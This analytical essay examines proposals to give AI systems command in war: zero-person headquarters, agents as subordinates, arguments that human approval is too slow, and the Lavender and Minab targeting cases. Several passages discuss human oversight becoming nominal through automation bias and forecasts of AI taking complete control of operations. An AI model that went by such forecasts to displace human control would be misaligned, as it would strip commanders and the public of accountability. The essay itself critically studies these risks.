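The claim about people in the loop depends mostly on speed. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to approve recommendations in bundles, or without properly reading them. If they do, last-minute approval is a poor safeguard. Annett and Giordano (2026) want human choices to guide the fighting, but they write in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI requests approval for a particular strike, it is already far too late. The failure of last-minute approval could be a reason to move the human decision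 earlier instead of removing it.

Hill and Gerras argue that Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, so machines could replace soldiers they will not be able to recruit. Authoritarian rulers also fear their own armies, and autonomous systems would let them rely less on soldiers who might turn against them. Both countries also fear falling behind the United States.

These motives are weak reasons to put AI in command. An army needs very few generals, so a shortage of recruits is a poor reason to replace them, though it is a good reason to buy robots. A ruler who doesn't trust generals might also distrust a program that makes its own decisions, or the engineers who maintain it. The fear of falling behind makes sense only if empowered AI would fight better than a force under human command. If it fought worse, the sensible response to a rival who adopted it would be not to copy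 them. So this part of the case already depends on AI having the ability that Hill and Gerras want to establish.

Hill and Gerras separate "should not" from "cannot", but their conclusion that the United States needs to lead in developing empowered AI is itself a claim about what should be done. They argue that moral objections have rarely stopped terrible weapons, that states govern a weapon better once both sides have it, and that a country without such weapons would have no part in arms control negotiations. They want a new generation of arms control experts to work on the problem while the systems are still in development.

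The historical record is more mixed than Hill and Gerras suggest. In 1995, states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before such lasers had become a normal weapon. More fundamentally, being unable to stop others from doing something does not make it right or wise to do it too. To make that case, they would have to show that falling behind is more dangerous than the systems themselves. They mention both dangers but don't compare them in detail.

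Hill and Gerras also make a moral argument for the machine, suggesting that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI designed only to support decisions. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants as less human, for instance less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, if they believed an algorithm rather than an analyst had selected the applicants. The result is disturbing if it carries over to targeting, but hiring is very different from deciding whom to bomb. The research also concerned how people behave with algorithms, so it is no evidence that a machine would choose more compassionately.

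The most useful part of Hill and Gerras's case is their standard for success, that AI should be "better than the best". They want rigorous, fair tests against human experts in simulations of complex and uncertain battles. They accept that AI might fail, but they would conclude that it cannot succeed only after an honest effort that would probably last decades and cost at least hundreds of billions of dollars.

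That might be reasonable as research policy, but it makes Hill and Gerras's forecast very hard to refute. It also fits badly with their advice to assume that AI will inevitably surpass human decision-making in war, and sooner than people expect. That assumption is unproven, like the assumptions of human superiority they ask the armed forces to give up.

Lacey (2026) is blunter in *Humanity's Last Order*, and expects AI to have complete control of military operations after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements. Lacey also expects any country that insists on keeping people in the loop, or even on the loop, to lose. The prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning models that perform every cognitive task at least as well as people. If fighting a battle is a cognitive task, AGI can by definition do it as well as people, so the disagreements are about when such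 models will arrive and whether command is only a cognitive task. Lacey thinks officers would still need to study war and understand it as deeply as possible.

### A headquarters with no people

In *What are all these people doing here?*, Ellis (2025) imagined a headquarters with nobody in it and asked where people would have to be brought back. Most proposals instead start from an existing headquarters and ask what to hand over to AI. Ellis, a British consultant, presented the idea at a research symposium in Stockholm. Ellis thought researchers on AI in command had been too cautious because they usually studied one small part of the process, assumed that the AI would support a human operator, and left everything else as it was.

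The "Zero Person Headquarters" is a fairly senior national or multinational headquarters. AI and other software in the cloud carry out all its functions. It communicates normally with the headquarters above, beside and below it, and with host governments, aid organisations and the press. It could respond quickly, take in large amounts of data and move without lorries, and it would have no staff for an enemy to find and kill. Ellis asks whether it could work and, if it would need people somewhere, whether that need would be temporary or permanent.

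Ellis lists ten challenges but doesn't sort them into temporary and permanent ones. One way to sort them is to imagine the software improving until it does every task as well as the best officer. Any challenge that remains can't be due to a lack of skill.

Much of a staff's ordinary work would survive this test. The headquarters could combine reports, track fuel, compare routes and write orders. Several of Ellis's challenges would ease as the software improved, including the need for new AI capabilities and the difficulty of working with other forces' systems. The loss of tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced officers have never written down, might ease too. The infrastructure would still need people to support it, so some staff would be relocated rather than replaced.

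Legal responsibility would not get any easier. Australian doctrine, for example, reserves command for human beings, so even perfect software would not qualify.

Diplomacy is difficult for AI partly because it takes skill and partly because it takes standing. Suppose the headquarters wants the mayor of a riverside town to clear the main street before the crossing. Good software might understand the mayor's worries and write persuasively in the local language, and Ellis lists limited language ability as a human weakness. But the mayor will ask who will pay for damaged houses, and a promise of compensation is worthless unless a government backs it. A government could authorise the software to promise up to a certain sum, but the mayor could still refuse to deal with software.

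Leadership is also partly a matter of skill, such as writing clear orders and noticing that a unit is exhausted. But soldiers may follow a commander partly because the commander shares their danger or will have to face their families, and software has no life to risk. It is less clear how much soldiers need this from a distant headquarters whose staff they never meet. Software might learn ethical judgement if that means reaching the conclusions thoughtful people would reach, but more learning won't help if it means that someone must bear responsibility for the choice.

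Whether the obstacles to AI command are temporary or permanent depends on whether AI lacks skill or standing. Engineers can work on a lack of skill, but a lack of standing will last until lawmakers, allies and soldiers change their minds, which they might. Legislatures already let companies, which are not people, own property and sign contracts. An AI general could later be given some form of legal personality too, though Parliament could not make soldiers trust it.

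Two of the drawbacks would arise outside the headquarters. Ellis mentions the effect on careers, and an army with no junior staff officers in its headquarters would have few ways to train future generals. The other drawback is that these headquarters would have no officers to take over when the network fails, as Jensen and Strohmeyer would have them do.

Ellis offers this as a thought experiment for workshops and a starting point for practical trials. Someone might run just the intelligence, operations or planning branch without people, which would be much easier to learn from than an argument about whole headquarters.

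### Agents as subordinates

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Cody Nichols (2026) places AI between an aid and a commander. Nichols objects to the Pentagon's posters telling people to "use" AI, because people use tools but command forces. Nichols argues that officers should organise agents under commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models the unit controls. An agent that receives a mission and an intent from a commander becomes part of an "agentic warfighting unit".

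Nichols has practised this as a hobby since 2023, with dozens of agents running on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers. The agents' mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do, and they follow Nichols's intent even when Nichols is out of reach. This is some evidence that agents can work from an intent, though Nichols admits to failing to convey one before learning how. The stakes are much lower than in battle, because a misunderstanding results only in an unwanted graphics card.

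Nichols is more careful about qualifications. The research organisation Model Evaluation and Threat Research measures the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, counted in the time a human expert would need. In 2023, that was four minutes. By August 2026, it had passed 16 hours, the longest the organisation could reliably measure. Nichols finds this average useful for tracking progress but not for judging a subordinate, because results on individual tasks are so uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes an expert 30 hours. It also failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

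Nichols proposes certifying agents task by task, as armies already certify units. But agents' uneven record is a bigger problem for mission command than Nichols allows. A colonel can reasonably expect a captain who passes a hard test to manage easier things, and so can trust the captain in a situation neither of them foresaw. An agent's success at a hard task is much weaker evidence that it can do an easier one. Certification covers the tasks on a list, but a commander gives an intent because something not on the list may happen.

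For Nichols, ordering a person into a post makes that person answerable, but ordering an agent into one does not, so commanders must own every authority and every risk. This position is close to human command with AI-supported control. Nichols and the human-centric view disagree mostly about how much initiative the subordinate should have. Under this arrangement, a commander also owns the risk of dozens of subordinates at once, each with a different and uneven record.

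### Pfaff's third position

C. Anthony Pfaff, a philosopher and retired colonel at the U.S. Army War College, rejects the ladder altogether. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) advises against treating an AI model as a staff officer, because people then ask only whether its estimates are accurate. Pfaff argues that they should ask whether the whole organisation of people and machines understands the battle well enough to act.

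The view rests on distributed cognition, the idea that thinking can take place across a group of people and their tools. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but they can with pencil and paper, and it would be strange to ask whether the person or the paper did the multiplication. Pfaff also draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which the crew fix the ship's position by combining what each of them knows with charts and instruments. If an army works like this, then it is just as strange to ask whether a person or a machine does the thinking.

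Pfaff watched the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI targeting over four years. The software sped up the old process and also changed who did what. It took over much of the sorting and matching, which left the staff more time to test their interpretation of the situation and decide how much risk to accept.

Pfaff thinks reliability is a workable test for a program that identifies tanks, since someone can check its answers and retrain it. Plans are harder to judge this way, because a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the thinking behind it. Drawing on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, Pfaff also warns that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose the skills they would need to catch its rare mistakes.

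Pfaff therefore wants to measure fit, or how well the arrangement of people, tools and data suits the place where it has to fight. For example, sensors pick up a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley, and a model flags their formation as unusual because it is too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers in the operations centre wonder whether the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They set the model to search for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either idea. Meanwhile, without anyone asking, the model looks through old reports for a precedent.

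**Representational fit** is about the picture. The system should detect the vehicles, show their spacing clearly, and indicate how sure it is, without burying the staff in detail or giving away its own position by transmitting too much. For the detection of anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, a standard measure in machine learning. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real anomalies that the model catches:

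F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten formations in the valley are hiding something. One model raises 20 alarms and catches eight of the ten, so its precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its F1 score is 0.53. Another raises only four alarms, all of them correct. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 40% and its F1 score is 0.57. The second model scores higher although it misses six of the ten. A commander worried about hidden missiles would probably prefer the first, so even with a measure this simple, someone has to decide which mistakes matter more.

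To assess **inferential fit**, the staff should list the competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing special is going on, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. The vehicles may be guarding air defences, they may be a feint, or their drivers may just be bad at keeping formation. Radar signals from behind the vehicles would favour the first explanation. The staff should also ask whether an explanation is consistent with what they know about the enemy's doctrine and the wider campaign, and whether it is strong enough to act on, which depends on how much risk the commander will take.

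**Adaptive fit** concerns how well the organisation adjusts after it acts. Say the brigade fires on the suspected air defences and later finds that they were wooden decoys. A well-adapted organisation would change how it reads dispersed formations and might ask whether it had been pursuing the right goal. Pfaff would have staffs repeat all the measurements in every cycle and watch the trend. The fit only has to be better than the enemy's.

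These are sensible things to check, and they would catch failures that a test of the model alone would miss. But Pfaff has not tested the proposed measures, and several depend on the judgement of the people inside the system. If the officers and the software share a mistaken idea about the enemy, the officers may well rate a bad explanation as highly plausible. The results of acting on it should eventually expose the mistake, but only after it has done some harm.

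The question of whether a person or a machine should decide also remains. An army could run the same headquarters twice, once with an officer approving each target and once without, and compare the fit. This would improve the question by narrowing it to one decision at a time, but the army would still have to decide whether a person should make that decision. If the headquarters adapted better without the officer, fit alone would be a reason to remove the officer. Pfaff wants systems to preserve human judgement, partly on the grounds that AI can augment but not replicate people's ability to reason from ambiguous cues. That claim, whether about present or future machines, needs its own evidence. A moral reason for preserving human judgement would not come from the measures of fit.

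Pfaff's account is also unclear about who decides. In one place, Pfaff says that people judge, prioritise and accept responsibility while AI systems compute and predict. In another, he says that people, machines and even the environment share "decision authority". Thinking can be spread across an organisation, as it is on the ship, but the ship still has a captain who commands it. Similarly, a person or a piece of software in the valley has to order the strike or hold fire, and either could do so regardless of which had contributed more to the thinking.

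Pfaff acknowledges that this makes accountability difficult but doesn't resolve the problem. Armies now hold commanders responsible for what they should have known. If that rule stays, commanders may avoid systems they can't fully understand. If armies relax it to cover only what commanders could actually know, people can use an opaque machine as an excuse for human failure.

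## The argument that people are too slow

A person can judge a strike beforehand only if there is time to look at it. Hill and Gerras think that in a high-intensity war there won't be. This gives them an argument against human approval that would hold even if officers judged better than machines:

1. AI-enabled war will produce more decisions per minute than people can weigh.
2. A person who has to approve each decision will therefore become a bottleneck.
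3. Under that pressure, the person will approve decisions in bundles, defer to the machine or change its settings.
4. So human control will survive only in name.

Hill and Gerras expect a flood of decisions because there will be more sensors, large numbers of autonomous vehicles and weapons, and networks that make them all depend on one another. That dependence makes delays harmful. If an officer takes two minutes too long to approve a strike on a radar, the drones due to fly past it may already be in range, and every later recommendation that assumed the radar was destroyed is out of date.

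They illustrate the problem with an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and Ethel have to wrap chocolates passing on a conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they hide the unwrapped ones in their mouths, clothes and hats. The supervisor sees that none have got through unwrapped and orders the belt to speed up. A general who measured a targeting cell by how many targets it approved per hour could make the same mistake.

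### One officer, sixty recommendations

Suppose software sends an officer 60 recommended targets an hour, and a proper check takes three minutes. The officer can check 20 an hour, so:

backlog after *t* hours = (60 − 20) × *t*

After one hour, 40 recommendations are waiting, which will take two hours to check. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 320 are waiting, and the newest will not be checked for another 16 hours. The officer can keep up only by cutting each check to one minute.

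The headquarters could also add people. Three officers could check 60 recommendations an hour between them if the recommendations arrived at even intervals. In practice they would come in bursts, and officers with no spare time never catch up after a burst, so the headquarters would need a fourth officer. Hill and Gerras doubt that help will be available in a hard fight, when everyone needs it. They expect officers to improvise, because giving up goes against military culture.

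An officer who bundles decisions approves a whole package at once, such as "suppress the air defences on the far bank", which might contain 30 targets. The officer understands the purpose but may not know that one of the 30 is next to a clinic. Hill and Gerras say that such an officer is really on the loop, whatever the rules call it. Commanders have always approved actions in packages. A colonel who orders a company to clear the far bank does not approve every shot, but relies on the captain and the soldiers to look at what they are shooting at. When software assembles the package, perhaps nobody has looked at the targets.

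Deference means accepting recommendations without following the checking procedure. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target gets through an hour's recommendations in 20 minutes. Researchers call the underlying habit automation bias. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes it as over-relying on an automated system despite contradictory evidence.

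The officer might also change the machine's settings without permission. Hill and Gerras list several ways, such as lowering the priority of some decisions, allowing more time for them, asking for shorter summaries, or letting the software handle more cases by itself. Each takes pressure off the officer, but other people may depend on the old settings. An officer who marks all bridges as low priority to clear the screen could delay a strike that a neighbouring brigade is waiting for. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small errors spread through complex, tightly connected systems. They add that such shortcuts tend to become routine because they work at first.

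Hill and Gerras attribute all three behaviours to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs. An officer who believes that every target deserves care, but cannot give it, may find it easiest to start believing that 20 seconds is enough. This is plausible, but Hill and Gerras did not test it on officers, and their main real-world example comes from Gaza.

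### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system they said the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender listed up to 37,000 people and was right about 90% of the time. Fortune (2024) repeated the figures but said it could not verify the officers' accounts.

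One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage explaining that this was to make sure the target was male. Hill and Gerras quote the officer as claiming to have "zero added value as a human". Another officer told the reporters that "the targets never end", with 36,000 more waiting.

If the account is accurate, the reviewers deferred to the system almost entirely. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who did not belong on it, and reviewers who checked only that a target was male could not have identified the men listed by mistake.

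The account supports the bottleneck argument less well when it comes to time. The same officer spoke of doing "dozens" of targets a day. Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, while an eight-hour day would allow eight minutes for each. The officer may have had other duties, or orders to act before a target moved, but the number of targets alone did not make 20-second checks necessary. Some of the haste came from policy. According to Longreads, the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check why the machine had chosen a name.

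The Israeli military disputes much of this. The Washington Times (2024) quoted its statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The military also said that analysts must make independent checks, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. An intelligence source, however, called human review of every target "not feasible at all". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree. It compares Lavender to a specialised search engine that gathers data about people, and says the real dispute is over how well analysts vetted the results before a bombing.

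RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes from the available evidence that the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully assess the claims in that dispute without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

The evidence is clearer that some Israeli officers wanted speed. According to the +972 text in Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had written of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The argument that people are too slow was already a reason for building such systems before Hill and Gerras used it to make a prediction about them.

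### Operation Epic Fury

The United States began its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that this was more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They report 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

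Besides finding targets, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each one and drafted courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon was reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal.

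A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, fewer than in the example of the single officer. Checking each target for three minutes would have taken 50 hours of work, or three people on duty at any time. Checking each for an hour would have taken 42 people on duty at any time. That is a lot of trained staff, but a country planning a war can choose to assign them, so a bottleneck at this pace would have been partly the result of a staffing decision.

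*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ended its programme for limiting civilian harm in 2025, months before the war. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own civilian-harm team had gone from ten people to one by July 2026. Ten people working twelve hours each would have had about seven minutes for each of the first day's 1,000 targets, while one person would have had 43 seconds.

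### The school in Minab

A UN fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the campaign. The mission reported that 157 people were killed, 123 of them children, and saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 had died.

The accounts largely agree that the targeting data was outdated. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound, and US records still labelled the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, separate entrances and walls dividing the school from the compound. According to Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), some analysts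 noticed the change, but it never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst's note that others missed because the systems did not share data.

Officers are supposed to compare old target data with newer images before a strike. In this case, they apparently did not do so thoroughly enough. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* passes on the explanation that the opening phase was moving too fast.

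AI's role is less certain. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" had helped to pick targets but that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) reports that in March, officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry thought it unlikely that the error had started with AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people outright.

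People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg, for its later investigation, that Maven had included the mislabelled site among the recommended targets, that some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much, and that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises these findings and notes that the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October. A week earlier, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) had reported plans to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

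The March and September accounts are compatible, because people can leave a wrong label in a database and software can then carry it onto a target list that other people trust. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify such failures.

Minab is therefore good evidence that a person's approval may protect nobody, but weaker evidence that speed was the cause. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Extra time alone would not have changed that, because they also needed newer information. The United States made a similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners using old maps had put the intended target in the wrong place.

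Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using more AI makes some sense, because software can quickly do the tedious work of comparing old and new images of thousands of sites. But an officer who trusted one program too much may also trust a second one that agrees with it.

### A fast wrong decision

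The bottleneck argument makes a strong case against relying on last-minute approval. Kahn similarly calls the human in the loop a source of false security. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The argument that people are too slow is an incomplete case for empowered military AI, because removing an officer who adds nothing saves 20 seconds without changing the targets or preventing any mistakes.

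Whether faster approval is better depends on the errors it lets through. Suppose that six of the 60 recommendations from the earlier example are wrong and that a three-minute check catches every mistake. In an hour, an officer who checks properly approves 18 good strikes, stops two bad ones and lets 40 recommendations lapse. An officer who approves everything allows 54 good strikes and six bad ones. Approving everything therefore adds 36 good strikes and six bad ones, so it is better only if a bad strike does less than six times as much harm as a good strike does good.

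A ship's crew under missile attack might accept less accurate decisions in exchange for speed, since a wrong decision may only waste an interceptor and a late one may sink the ship. That trade looks terrible for strikes on buildings in a town. Lawfare argues more generally that bad data leads to bad results, and that AI produces them at unprecedented speed and scale.

AI targeting could also make each strike more accurate, as its supporters might argue. But in *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the first American uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased when the military introduced Maven, though other changes in the campaign could also have caused the increase.

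Sometimes a person should leave a task to the computer. Kahn's example is the F/A-18, a fighter launched from aircraft carriers by catapult. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and corrections make a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, pilots should "attempt to remain out of the loop" but watch closely. This works because the launch is a narrow task that the Navy has repeated many times, and because nobody on the deck is trying to fool the computer, the way an enemy does by parking decoys in a valley.

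### Reliable machines get less scrutiny

Better software would reduce the number of mistakes, but it would also make officers less likely to look for them. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe how perceived reliability leads people to defer to a system once it can select and carry out actions by itself. Pfaff's warning about lost attention and lost skills points the same way. The effect is easy to put in numbers:

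errors that get through = error rate × share of errors the officer misses

Suppose a program that recommends strikes is wrong 10% of the time, and a wary officer misses a fifth of its errors. Then 2% of all recommendations are errors that get through. If engineers cut the program's error rate to 2% and the officer stops checking, 2% still get through, so the strikes are no better even though the program makes a fifth as many errors.

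Even so, at an error rate of 1%, the unchecked program would beat the old arrangement. The danger is that a headquarters may keep treating the officer as a safeguard long after the officer has stopped being one. Attention is also hard to sustain when errors are rare. If one recommendation in 500 is wrong, an officer who sees 60 an hour meets a mistake about once every eight hours. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screening, so they insert fake weapon images to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A targeting cell could do the same with false targets, provided nobody could fire on them.

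Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, so an officer may mistake fluency for reliability and defer to the program without good reason. They also warn that operators may instead distrust a system whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and work around it.

### Who sets the pace

Not every military decision needs to be made at machine speed. A drone swarm or an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, but a brigade crosses a river at the speed of its boats and lorries, and the decision to cross usually takes hours or days. A planning staff may use software to draft options faster, as Air Force experiments have tried to do, without forcing the commander to choose faster.

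The school in Minab was also in a fixed location. An attacker may have good reasons to strike many sites on the first day, before the enemy can disperse or fire back, but these are reasons to prepare the list carefully beforehand, which is possible when the sites are buildings. In Gaza, too, the military's own software produced most of the queue of targets, if the officers' account is right. An army that builds software to produce targets also controls how fast its staff must work through them.

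Hill and Gerras could reply that an enemy with faster machines will take that choice away. In a battle between large numbers of drones, they are probably right, and asking a person to approve each shot would be futile. So the argument is convincing for some kinds of decisions, and armies would do better to define which kinds than to apply it to all of war.

People can also make some decisions in advance. Annett and Giordano want the degree of autonomy to vary with the risk. They also want compulsory human checkpoints when an operation passes set escalation thresholds, and logs that others can audit. In the queue example, the commander might let the software handle vehicles in open desert and reserve every building for the officer. If ten of the 60 recommendations are buildings, the officer has six minutes for each instead of one.

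Such rules work only if the facts that trigger them are correct. A rule against striking schools would not have saved the one in Minab, because the database listed it as a military facility, but a rule against striking any building without images that had been compared recently might have. Limits set in advance can also be changed, and an officer with a backlog may be tempted to loosen them, which is a good reason not to give that officer the power to do so. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes another kind of limit: a required pause, independent audit and public accounting after grave harm to civilians.

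AI may even slow decisions down at the highest level. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) simulated a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with experts on technology and the region. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options and predicted their consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table, so the assistant became one more source they had to assess before trusting it.

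The scenario also included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which could take time to disprove while the public demanded action. The experts then heard that China had removed people from its decision-making loop, and they could no longer tell whether an aggressive move was deliberate or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate after an accidental killing by an AI-enabled weapon than after one involving only a human operator. A government that responded to such an accident at machine speed could start a war that neither side wanted.

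Chivvis and Kavanagh acknowledge that delay could leave the United States a step behind. But an AI assistant that questions assumptions and adds overlooked options might be worth the extra hours. They also saw that officials short of time might instead simply go along with the AI, and one expert compared having it in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

This was one workshop with an imaginary assistant and no comparison group, so it can't show how often leaders would slow down or defer. Its experts were senior and could stop to ask questions. A lieutenant with 40 targets waiting may not feel free to do that, and commanders who want such questions would have to give the lieutenant the time and authority to hold up a strike.

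## What "beyond human limits" can mean

The phrase "beyond human limits" has at least five meanings, and a machine that fits one may not fit the others. For example, software that approves a target in one second is faster than any officer, but people who say that AI will exceed human limits in war usually mean more than speed.

| What the machine does | A military example | The evidence it needs |
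|---|---|---|
| Works faster than people | Drafts three plans for a river crossing in ten seconds | Times for people and machine on the same task, with results of the same quality |
| Holds more information than people | Keeps track of the fuel and ammunition in every vehicle of an army corps | Tests of whether it notices the few facts that matter, and whether they improve the plan |
| Does a task better than the best people | Plans crossings that beat those of the army's best staffs | Many contests against strong staffs under fair conditions |
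| Solves what people had tried and failed to solve | Breaks a cipher that codebreakers had given up on | A history of serious attempts, and an answer that others can check |
| Produces answers people cannot follow even afterwards | Wins by attacking in a place that still makes no sense to anyone after the war | Proof that the answer is right, and serious attempts to explain it that fail |

"Superhuman" means better than the best people at a particular task. The task has to be named, because a program could be superhuman at scheduling tanker aircraft and hopeless at working out what an enemy wants. Solving a famous problem is a different achievement because it takes only one success. The same machine might still do worse than a good professional on most ordinary problems.

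### Evidence for a different claim

Speed is the easiest of the five to demonstrate, so people often offer it as evidence of quality. Pfaff writes that an army needs to decide both faster and better than its enemy, but that only "faster" is easy to measure. A program that drafts plans in seconds shows that planning can be faster, but not that the plans are better. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects official statements about AI from several countries. Japan's defence ministry simply wanted quicker decisions by 2027, while the US Department of Defense wrote that AI lets leaders "make better decisions faster", implying that speed and quality come together.

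Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then US secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." But the human would lose by deciding too late, and that is not evidence that the machine chooses well when both have enough time.

People also mistake having more information for foresight. A Russian text in the collection describes the prospect of AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". Probasco and colleagues respond that someone who tosses a coin thousands of times can become very sure that it is fair but still cannot predict the next toss. Likewise, knowing the position of every enemy vehicle would not reveal a decision that the enemy commander had yet to make.

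A plan that nobody can follow may be brilliant or it may be nonsense, so a commander would need some reason besides its obscurity to think it was right.

### Problems people had failed to solve

The best evidence that AI can solve what people could not comes from mathematics and cryptography in 2026.

Ott-Heinrich Keller set out the Jacobian conjecture in 1939, and Stephen Smale included it in a 1998 list of 18 hard problems for the next century, according to a New Scientist report reproduced by Human Progress. It concerns maps made of polynomials, which take in several numbers and return just as many. Keller conjectured that if such a map is reversible near every point, meaning that no two neighbouring inputs give the same output, then the whole map is reversible, so that no two inputs anywhere give the same output.

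In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map for which this is false. The company's model Claude Fable 5 had found it after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, asked about the problem. The map takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

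Anyone can check by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map as a whole is not reversible. The remaining step is to calculate the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around a point. It equals −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently confirmed the result by computer.

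In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calls this check extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The determinant of a typical map of this size has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant. All of them must be zero at once, and the map has far fewer coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians explained the map within days. At its core, it multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, but they are far enough apart that the map is still reversible around each of them. Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, but can verify it by calculation. The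 counterexample is therefore strong evidence that AI can solve problems people had failed to solve, but it gives no reason to think people can't understand the answers.

The case closest to military work involves HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave it project management advice.

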